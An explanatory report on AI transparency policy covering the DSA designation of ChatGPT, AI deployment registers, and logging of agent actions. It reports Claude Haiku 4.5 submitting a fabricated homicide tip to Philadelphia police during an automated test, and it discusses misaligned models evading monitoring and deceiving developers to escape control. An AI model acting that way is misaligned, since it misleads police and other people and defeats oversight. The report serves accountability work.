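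OpenAI supplied that figure, which counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. The company had already declared 120.4 million users in October 2025 (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*), so the Commission took about ten months to act. The latest count, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

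The stricter duties begin around the end of December 2026. The Commission's announcement allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", and four months from 31 August end on 31 December. PPC Land also gave the end of December, but MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which is a month early.

In early December 2026, the DSA did not yet require OpenAI to have an ad repository or a procedure for researchers. OpenAI was already publishing user counts and transparency reports, which the DSA also requires of smaller search engines.

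### Why a search engine?

Under the DSA, a search engine must let people query the whole web, at least in principle, but it may present results "in any format". ChatGPT can search the web and write up what it finds, with links. The Commission therefore called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Stieffatre, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, quotes a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X.

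The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform rather than a search engine. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that OpenAI might have welcomed that label, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload. It would have implied that the model's answers were someone else's content.

Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. Paying users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with added instructions and files, and publish them where any registered user can find them. Publishing a GPT this way is much like posting on a platform. The Commission used the word "hybrid" but designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

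### Does the designation cover conversations?

OpenAI did not contest the search engine label, but the label does not settle how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Under the narrow reading, for example, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election but may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for, according to Stan, who cites Politico.

Some of the worst reported harms would not be covered, because they can occur in conversations that involve no web search. Lorente and Gardhouse recount a New York Times investigation that reported ChatGPT had reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication.

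The argument for a wider reading starts from Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service and "its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a related system. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system" behind a designated service. ChatGPT switches to search automatically, so users don't choose between two products, and one conversation can move in and out of search several times without the user noticing.

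There are also good arguments against this. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Jahangir, says that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the ordinary sense of the word. The Commission has also limited earlier designations to parts of a service. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its Channels feature. Those limits would mean little if everything in the same app counted as a related system.

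The DSA governs intermediaries, which it assumes are roughly neutral about content that other people produce, but a chatbot produces most of its content itself. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University raises this problem in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) favours judging a service by its function, but notes that no court has yet applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI. Lorente and Gardhouse go furthest, suggesting that even a chatbot without web access resembles a search engine because its training has stored much of the internet's information in the model. That seems a stretch, since such a model can't search any website.

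The related-system argument is stronger for some functions than for others. Memory carries facts about a user from one session to the next and can change what a search returns, so it is hard to call unrelated. The model that writes the search answers is plainly related. An agent that compares hotels online is searching, but the definition doesn't mention booking a room. Ordinary chat is the hardest case, and the Commission will probably have to decide it when it reads OpenAI's first risk assessment.

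### Risk assessments, moderation reports and recommendations

OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because AI models change often and there is little guidance. A new model could alter millions of answers about vaccines without adding any visible feature. If OpenAI treats such updates as routine, its assessments will describe systems it has already replaced.

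OpenAI must also make changes based on the assessment. Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms inside the app for users at immediate risk. Laureline Lemoine told Jahangir companies that don't plan for these duties might launch new features later in Europe.

OpenAI must also publish moderation reports twice a year and pay for an annual audit. Barata points out that the company builds some of a chatbot's content policies into the system instead of writing them as rules. An auditor can compare a deleted post with the rule it supposedly broke, but if a model has learned in training to avoid a subject, there may be no separate decision to examine. OpenAI will also have to decide whether a refusal to answer counts as moderation, which could greatly change the totals it reports.

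Article 38 requires at least one recommendation option that doesn't use profiling, such as a chronological feed on a social network. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, suggests that ChatGPT might comply by letting users switch off memory and open a temporary chat. But the chatbot would still use whatever the person had said earlier in that session. A user who mentions a pregnancy and then asks about party manifestos might get different sources from one who mentions a mortgage. Outsiders could test this by asking the same question after different opening messages.

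### Ads and "context hints"

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European countries in late August 2026. Only users of the free version and the cheap Go subscription see them, as "sponsored" cards below the answers. PPC Land reports that OpenAI at first chose ads by conversation topic, general location and type of device. OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers.

The ad repository must cover the EU, but the DSA does not automatically extend to Norway, which is listed in the OpenAI announcement quoted by Penfrat (2026). OpenAI could therefore leave out an ad that ran only in Norway.

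Advertisers help decide where their ads appear by giving OpenAI "context hints", descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their products. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints behind each ad, which would show whether a company can ask for its ads to appear when someone describes health symptoms or relationship trouble. If a lender asked for conversations about gambling losses, for instance, a repository without the hints would show only an ordinary loan ad, and nobody could tell that the lender had sought out people in difficulty.

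Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to resist. Article 39 requires a company to disclose targeting parameters when an ad is meant for "particular groups of recipients", and OpenAI could argue that a hint selects conversations, not people. That reading of the text is plausible but doesn't fit its purpose well. People describing their gambling losses are a group, at least during the conversation, and a lender would want to reach them because of those losses. Google's repository already lists "contextual signals" as a kind of targeting.

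Ads are also the part of ChatGPT that outsiders can check most easily. The same ad appears to many users, so volunteers could submit screenshots of ads with the conversations cropped out, and researchers could look for each ad in the repository. Researchers could also use test accounts to raise chosen subjects and record which advertisers appear. If questions about debt counselling kept producing ads from one lender whose published hints listed only "personal finance", the discrepancy would need an explanation.

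### What is public in a private conversation?

The right to public data gives researchers access to whatever is "publicly accessible" on a service's interface, which on ChatGPT is not much. Custom GPTs are the clearest example, because users can search for them. A researcher could look for ones that pose as doctors, for instance. But custom GPTs are also the part of ChatGPT most like a platform, so OpenAI might argue that a search engine's duties don't extend to them.

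Shared conversations are a less clear case. A user can create a link that lets anyone who has it open a conversation, but Lorente and Gardhouse found no public directory of these links within ChatGPT. Some users will have posted their link on a public forum and others will have sent it to one friend, and the address alone doesn't show which. It would be reasonable to let researchers collect only the links that people have posted publicly.

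No regulator or court has ruled on whether "publicly accessible" includes the answers researchers get by questioning ChatGPT themselves. Anyone can ask ChatGPT who is standing in an election, so the service is public even though each answer is new. If such answers are included, eligible researchers could put thousands of questions to ChatGPT automatically, and OpenAI's terms could not forbid it, just as X's terms may not forbid scraping. Otherwise, they will need OpenAI's permission. This question may matter more than custom GPTs and shared links together, because large-scale testing is the main way to study a chatbot from outside.

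### Logs for vetted researchers

Researchers would have to request everything else through vetted access, and the Irish coordinator would decide on each request. That access is only for research on systemic risks, so the dispute over related systems affects it too. If OpenAI must assess the risks of chat, researchers have a strong claim to data about chat.

The table gives some requests that researchers might make, and how each would fare if the duties covered only search.

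| Research question | Records to request | If only search is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Which news sites does ChatGPT rely on before an election? | Queries, pages fetched and pages cited | Available |
| Does memory change the sources a user gets? | Stored facts in use at each search, with the results | Probably available |
| Do loan ads reach people who describe debts? | Context hints and the topics of conversations where each ad appeared | Unclear for ads outside search |
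| Did a new model give worse health advice? | Pre-launch test results and dates of model changes | Search answers only |
| How does ChatGPT treat a user in crisis over several weeks? | Conversations and safety-filter alerts | Probably refused |

Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam told Jahangir that the right might even extend to training data or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, if researchers needed them to identify a risk. OpenAI would certainly object, citing trade secrets and security. For most of the questions above, logs and test results would be more useful than either.

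Delay may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse, while the coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application, so every temporary chat from before the application would normally have been deleted by the time researchers got an answer. If OpenAI objected and asked for mediation, a team that applied in January 2027 could wait until that autumn for any data.

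### Studying Google's AI summaries

Researchers can study AI search under the DSA before January. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, are part of a service that the Commission designated in 2023. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether these summaries harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites.

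Their September 2026 wording suggests that AlgorithmWatch already had Google's data. But nobody had obtained data through vetted access by 20 May, so either the data arrived over the summer or the wording refers to an application still under review. The inquiry has no reported findings so far.

Internal data could help show whether AI summaries reduce visits to other websites. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw a summary were almost half as likely to click through to other sites. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for simple questions that people would have settled without clicking. Showing summaries to some randomly chosen users and withholding them from others would give much stronger evidence. Only Google could run such a test, but vetted researchers can ask for one.

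The same inquiry would make sense for ChatGPT. The chatbot sent users to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier, but those visits don't show how many people read its answer without clicking through.

### What stays closed

Much of what people do with OpenAI's models happens outside ChatGPT. A bank, for example, can build a customer chatbot on OpenAI's API. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes that such a business doesn't inherit ChatGPT's designation merely by using the model. If the bank's chatbot gives customers false advice about their mortgages, researchers can't use ChatGPT's designation to demand the bank's logs.

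The duties above also mostly don't cover agents. The Commission might examine an agent as a related system, but none of these duties requires OpenAI to keep a record of what agents do on other people's websites.

Outsiders also won't learn much about bans for misuse, because a search engine, unlike a platform, doesn't have to file statements of reasons. Each ban will be counted, at most, in a published total. If Lorente and Gardhouse's view that ChatGPT is partly a platform were accepted, OpenAI would have to report each removal of a custom GPT individually.

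Smaller chatbots fall outside the top tier. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* estimates that its AI chat service, Duck.ai, had 0.6 million monthly EU users in June 2026, so it would have to grow 75-fold to reach the threshold. The exemption is sensible for a search tool that size, but harder to defend for a companion chatbot with a few million lonely or very young users, who could come to serious harm in private conversations. If that chatbot never searched the web, it would not count as a search engine however large it grew.

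## What should a public register of AI deployments contain?

The EU's new duties for ChatGPT don't cover most of what other organisations do with OpenAI's models. A register of deployments could cover some of these uses if the organisations that use AI also had to file entries. Governments have run such registers since 2020, mostly for their own systems, and a 2024 count found 69 registers worldwide.

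### A model, a product or a use?

An entry can describe a model, a product built on the model, or one organisation's use of the product. The US government's inventory of its own AI shows how much this choice matters. In 2024, agencies listed commercial AI tools in the entries for individual uses. In 2025, they instead reported in a separate file whether they used such tools for any of 20 common tasks, such as summarising long reports. According to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft's assistant Copilot in that file. None had to explain what data they gave it or who checked its output.

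Suppose a benefits office uses Copilot to summarise claimants' medical reports, and one summary leaves out a diagnosis. An auditor could learn from the 2025 file only that the agency uses Copilot. A record of the product could show which files Copilot can open and whether Microsoft changed it that week, and a record of the model could show how often the model omits facts in tests. But only a record of the use could show whether anyone read the original report before the office refused the claim.

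So a register of uses is the most valuable kind, but its entries should link to records of the product and the model. If a model turns out to have a fault, an auditor can then find every office that uses that model.

### Registers in China, the UK and the Netherlands

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares two very different systems. One is China's, which registers services and large models separately. For a service, the company describes what it does and how it might affect users. For a model, the company must also submit material such as its test questions and its rules for labelling data. A company that doesn't register may be unable to launch.

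By November 2025 the Chinese register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous, so even a sparse register can give outsiders early notice. But the regulator publishes little more than names, purposes and registration numbers, which it posts in batches as Word files, and it does not release the companies' security assessments.

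The UK publishes far more information, with much less enforcement. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers government tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Each record has a short summary and a longer description of how the tool works, and anyone can search both. Campaigners have used these records to investigate government algorithms. In 2022 two police forces published a record for a tool, not yet deployed, that grades the risk of domestic abuse.

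Registration became compulsory for central government in February 2024, but departments that ignore the rule face no penalty. The number of records grew from fewer than ten in 2022 to about eighty in 2025. That number, like TikTok's count of labelled videos, means little without a total to compare it with. Each organisation also decides which changes are big enough to require an update.

The Dutch register is voluntary, and earlier studies summarised in the US paper found that Dutch organisations disclosed selectively and varied widely in how well they managed their entries. An organisation can also describe a system accurately but leave out the harm it does. Researchers who used algorithm registers to examine particular systems found problems, such as wrongful denials of benefits, that were missing from the register entries.

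### Three years of US inventories

The US study compared the federal inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Release | Entries | Fields | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Yes |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | None |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | New format, missing from 704 entries |

The entries had no lasting identifiers, so the researchers had to match them by title, description and office, and they checked the doubtful pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. An unmatched entry doesn't prove that an agency stopped using a system, because the agency may just have renamed it.

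Some of the reporting improved. The share of entries that left out who developed the system fell from about one in five to under 3%. But the 2025 form dropped useful questions, including whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

The most worrying changes affect the uses that most need scrutiny. In 2024, agencies had to answer extra questions, such as whether people could appeal, about any use that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. In 2025, a single "high-impact" category replaced the earlier labels for these uses. Of 272 linked uses that had carried the earlier labels, 44 were left out of the new category, so agencies no longer had to answer most of the extra questions about them. The rules required a written justification for 16 of the 44. The other 28 moved straight to the ordinary category, which required no justification, and agencies gave no reason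 for 18 of those 28.

The written justifications were often useless. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries that needed a justification. Two agencies also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Many answers also disappeared. Among 485 linked uses for which agencies had to state in both years whether the system involved personally identifiable information, 102 gained an answer in 2025 and 90 lost one. The Department of Justice accounted for 100 of the gains, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for 76 of the losses. In 2024 the VA listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, including lab results, medications and patients' race or ethnicity, but in 2025 it left those fields blank.

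Some of these blanks may have been answers that were simply late. After an April 2026 deadline, the VA completed its risk-management answers for most uses and moved the rest to categories that no longer required them. But a reader of the combined government file could not tell a late answer from a refusal. The study also cannot show whether the safeguards themselves changed, since it relies on what agencies published.

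It makes four recommendations:

1. Give every use a permanent identifier, keep old answers visible, and log every change to the questions.
2. Whenever a use moves into or out of a high-risk category, state the old and new category, who decided, on what evidence, and whether the system itself changed.
3. Mark why an answer is missing: overdue, no longer required, withheld by law, or not applicable.
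4. Describe human oversight in practical terms, including when the review happens, what the reviewers see, how much time and training they get, and whether they can reject the AI's output.

These are cheap fixes. Most of them ask agencies only to keep information they already had.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires a central database that, unlike most of these registers, covers private companies as well as public bodies. The database is for "high-risk" systems, which are those intended for uses listed in the Act, in areas such as schools, policing and the management of workers. It excludes general chatbots and coding agents with no such purpose.

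The provider, usually the company that sells the system, registers the product. Under Article 49, public authorities must also register their own use of it. Private firms that only use a system don't have to. A job applicant could therefore find out that a hiring system exists, but not which employers use it.

Most of the EU database will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. The exceptions are systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a secure section with fewer fields, and systems for critical infrastructure, which go into national registers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since smugglers could use knowledge of how border software selects people to avoid being searched. But several British police forces have published entries about their risk-assessment tools, so hiding every such system from the public seems excessive.

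A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its purpose is on the list, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human. The provider must still register the system. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to restore the requirement in a simpler form (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

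The simplification removed the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk, and the countries where the system is available. Both fields appear in the original list, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces. The provider must still name the legal exemption it relies on and keep its full assessment, which national authorities can request, but the public no longer gets the reasons. The US study found that agencies rarely explained why a use had left the high-risk category, and the EU has now created a similar gap by removing the summary from its form.

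The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law didn't move the separate article on registration, so companies might in theory have had to register by 2 August 2026. A report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* describes this confusion and adds that registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027. The later date makes more sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

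Even then, the database will have gaps, because systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. A company that has sorted job applicants with the same software since 2025, for example, might never appear in the database. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

### Models that AI companies use themselves

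AI companies also use their own models to write code, generate training data and test new models, sometimes before the public has access to them. A faulty or compromised model in that position could insert vulnerabilities into code or corrupt the training of its successors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report on such uses every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. They would give four answers priority:

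- which worrying behaviours the company monitors its models for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safety measures are in place;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Companies have two serious objections. One is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. If a company reports how much computing power goes to internal models, competitors might work out its research strategy, learn of a new model months early, or speed up their own automated research in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving exact figures only to regulators or outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements.

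This is a good answer for computing power, and the four priority answers wouldn't require such figures anyway. A regulator would learn a lot from knowing that human experts review 60% of a company's training changes, while a competitor would learn very little.

The other objection is that a precise description of a company's monitoring could help a hacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that the training methods that shape a model's behaviour are fairly safe to publish, but that details of the safeguards that catch violations should go only to trusted outsiders. Sharing those details with them can improve security. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

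It is harder to know whether to believe the reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify them, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later hold a false statement against a company. That seems too optimistic given how many gaps researchers found in ad repositories that the law already required. Letting outsiders examine the models directly is more convincing, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each did when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in 2026.

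### Nine fields for a minimal entry

A register also has to be short enough that people will fill it in. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a prototype register for differential privacy, a method that adds statistical noise to data to protect the individuals in it. They entered 21 real deployments and showed it to 16 practitioners, who were enthusiastic but worried about the effort and the risk of making their choices public. The lowest of the register's three tiers requires only basic facts such as the name, purpose and year.

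An AI register could work the same way, with a few lines for a shop's chatbot and a full entry for any system that can move money or affect someone's rights. An organisation that moved a system to a lower tier would have to publish its reasons.

The table shows a full entry for an AI agent that handles billing for a fictional utility, Northmere Water. The entry is dated October 2026.

| Field | Northmere's entry | What an auditor could ask |
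|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | NW-0042, with links to the product and model records | Is this the system we examined last year? |
| Version history | 2 March: launch on model A. 9 June: switch to model B | Which version was running on the day of a complaint? |
| Purpose | Answers billing questions and pays refunds to households | Does the company also use it for anything else, such as disconnections? |
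| Responsible organisation | Northmere (user), Tallis Software (supplier); contact: head of billing | Who must answer for a mistake, and who holds the logs? |
| Scale of use | July to September: 41,000 conversations, 6,200 automatic refunds | How many people could an error have affected? |
| Autonomy and tools | Reads accounts, sends emails, pays refunds up to £200 without approval | What is the worst it could do before anyone noticed? |
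| Human oversight | Two employees review larger refunds; July to September: 1,900 reviewed, 310 rejected | Do the reviewers ever overrule it? |
| Evaluations | February: outside firm tested 500 past cases, 4% wrong | Did anyone test the current version? |
| Incidents | 14 June: 212 customers refunded twice; fixed 17 June | What went wrong, and what did the company change? |

The fields are most useful in combination. The double refunds happened five days after Northmere switched models, and the only test dates from before the switch. An auditor would want to know why nobody tested model B, and could start with the logs from 9 to 17 June instead of reading a year of customers' messages. The reviewers rejected about 16% of the larger refunds, so they probably do read them. If they had rejected none, either the agent would be very good or the reviewers would be approving everything without looking.

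Northmere wrote all of this itself, so the auditor would still need to check it. The refund count is the easiest place to begin, because the company's bank has its own record of the payments. The incident field is the hardest to check, since customers who got paid twice may not have complained.

Northmere should also keep the agent's exact refund limit out of the public version. If customers can read that the agent pays up to £200 without approval, some will ask for £199. The public entry could mention only "small refunds", with the exact limit available to auditors and the regulator.

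## How could the actions of AI agents be recorded so that outsiders can check them?

A register can show an auditor which AI agents a company was running on a given day. To find out what one of them did, the auditor needs an action log with an entry for each step the agent took.

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented small tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a page of PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police knew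 nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October.

The table shows what a log entry for this tip would contain, and who was in a position to record each part.

| Field | The false tip | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | One run of the test | Anthropic |
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic |
| Instructing party | Anthropic, through an automated test | Anthropic |
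| Tool and action | Web form, with the name and contact fields left empty | Both |
| Target | The tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com | Both |
| Time | 18 July 2026 | Both |
| Result | Marked as spam and never forwarded | The website |
| Human approval | Apparently none | Anthropic |

The police had the text of the tip all along, but didn't know that a machine had written it.

### Who should keep the log?

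The developer of an agent can record the model's instructions and every tool it uses, but often can't see what happens afterwards on someone else's server. A business that deploys the agent knows which customer or employee gave the instruction and whether anyone approved the action. The operator of the website or other system that the agent acts on sees only the requests that the system receives.

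Several companies may be involved in a single task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, most of which ran on another company's GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with these agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. If such an agent sent a hundred people the wrong invoice, an auditor might need records from the model developer, HubSpot, the business and the email service. Unless the companies put the same task number on their records, the auditor would largely have to guess which ones belonged together.

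Ten of the 30 agents in the index showed users a detailed trace of their actions, and six showed only a summary. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a warning when the user reached a limit. The index team relied on public documents and demonstrations and didn't test the agents, so the companies may keep more records than they advertise. Even the detailed traces go to the user, so they are of little help to someone else whose website the agent has damaged.

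The developer seems best placed to keep the main record of an agent's actions, since it has the data for the most fields. But an auditor would also want the log kept by the system the agent acted on, because the developer doesn't control that log.

### Telling websites which agent is calling

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures: identifiers that tell others when they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring that can flag problems, and activity logs that investigators can use later. They suggested keeping more detailed logs for riskier agents. They also suggested that when people run an agent on rented computers without a developer watching, the cloud provider or the services the agent uses could keep some of the records.

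A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), argues for identifying each instance of a system, such as a single session. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once, so a shop that knows only that "Claude" placed a fraudulent order can't trace the order to anyone. The identifier could also link to information such as safety certificates or past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, also proposes ways to tie an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it, to report incidents, and to reverse an agent's actions.

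Websites could encourage agents to identify themselves by refusing those that don't, but an agent that looks like a person can still get in. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents published stable browser labels and network addresses that a website could check. Six used Chrome-like browser labels and home or local network addresses, so their visits looked like a human's.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically. OpenAI attaches a digital signature to each request the agent sends, and the website checks it against a public key that OpenAI has published. Anyone can copy a browser label, but producing the signature requires OpenAI's private key, so a valid signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The website would still have to ask OpenAI which user was behind the request.

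Some companies resist identifying their agents because websites may then block them. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". Perplexity has a point, since a shop might block agents merely to stop customers comparing prices, but that is a reason to limit how websites may use the identification. Some website owners, such as the owner of a police tip line, have a good reason to want agents to identify themselves.

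Privacy is a more serious objection. A permanent identifier would let websites follow a person's agent, and so the person, across the web. The developer could avoid most of this by issuing a new random identifier for each task and keeping the link to the user private. If something went wrong, the website would give the identifier to an auditor, who could look up the task in the developer's log.

### From logs to incident reports

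An action log records everything an agent does, including the thousands of steps where nothing goes wrong. An incident report exists only if someone notices a problem and thinks it is bad enough to report. Reports are much shorter and therefore easier to publish, but readers can't use them to work out how often an agent does the same thing harmlessly, or how many problems nobody noticed.

The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative curates, largely from news coverage. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with a snapshot of 1,365 records and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding categories such as deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. The organisations involved had detected only 24 of the 480 through their own monitoring,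 while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the other 456.

Organisations probably catch more than 5% of their AI failures, because when a company finds a fault and quietly fixes it, no journalist writes about it and it never enters the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their sample as publicly visible failures rather than a census. The database is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but not how often, and a rise in records may just mean that newspapers are covering AI more.

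The study also reports that 77.1% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a system goes on sale. That figure is weak evidence about companies' conduct. The researchers used automated coding to look for signs of monitoring in reports and structured data, and a news story about a faulty hiring tool may not mention the company's monitoring. The main duties for high-risk systems also don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so most of these organisations did not yet have to comply.

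Compliance appeared higher among incidents that organisations had detected themselves (87.5%) than among the rest (5.3%). But part of this gap comes from the definition, because the researchers used the method of detection as one of their signs of monitoring.

### What the law already requires

The AI Act requires both logs and incident reports. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies which fields a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies. Authorities can demand the logs, but the public can't.

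Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

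An agent that shops or fills in forms usually isn't a high-risk system, so these rules wouldn't cover most of what agents do. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but a false police tip that ended up in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The threshold for reporting is high. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion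 dollars in damage, from a single incident. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information.

A threshold this high spares the state from reading thousands of trivial reports, but the state also won't hear about small incidents that might have shown something worse was coming.

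### Crash reports for automated cars

The closest thing to a working public record of machines acting in the world is for cars. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes involving fully automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises.

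A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report it if the software handed control back to the driver a second earlier. A similar rule for agents might cover any harm that follows within a day of an agent's last action, even if a human clicked the final button.

At first, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it. A crash counted as serious if it involved a death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow. Operators of fully automated cars reported their other crashes monthly. In June 2025, NHTSA loosened these rules by extending the deadline to five days, no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow, and setting a $1,000 property damage threshold for the monthly reports.

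NHTSA publishes the crash reports as spreadsheets, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely withheld its accounts. Without these items, readers can see that a crash happened, and roughly where and when, but not what the car was doing. Withholding the equivalent items for an AI agent would hide the model version, the task and the explanation, leaving outsiders very little to audit.

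The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 Level 2 crashes over about ten months, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had far more cars with such systems on the road than its competitors, so these figures don't show that its system was more dangerous. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. A company can therefore appear less safe because it detects more of its crashes.

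Incident counts for agents would be misleading without the number of tasks completed. Suppose one company reports 60 incidents in 30 million completed tasks and another reports 10 in a million. The first has six times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per million tasks, against 10 per million for the second. A useful public record would therefore have to include the number of tasks, using a common definition of a task. Waymo publishes the miles its driverless cars cover, which lets researchers calculate crash rates, but it does so voluntarily.

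A reporting duty also depends on honest reports. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company had video of it. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. The car's video, a continuous record, exposed the omission, and investigators would need the same kind of access to an agent's log.

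### How to stop a company rewriting its log

An auditor who gets a log months after an incident needs to know that nobody has edited it since. Certificate Transparency is a well-tested method for this in website security.

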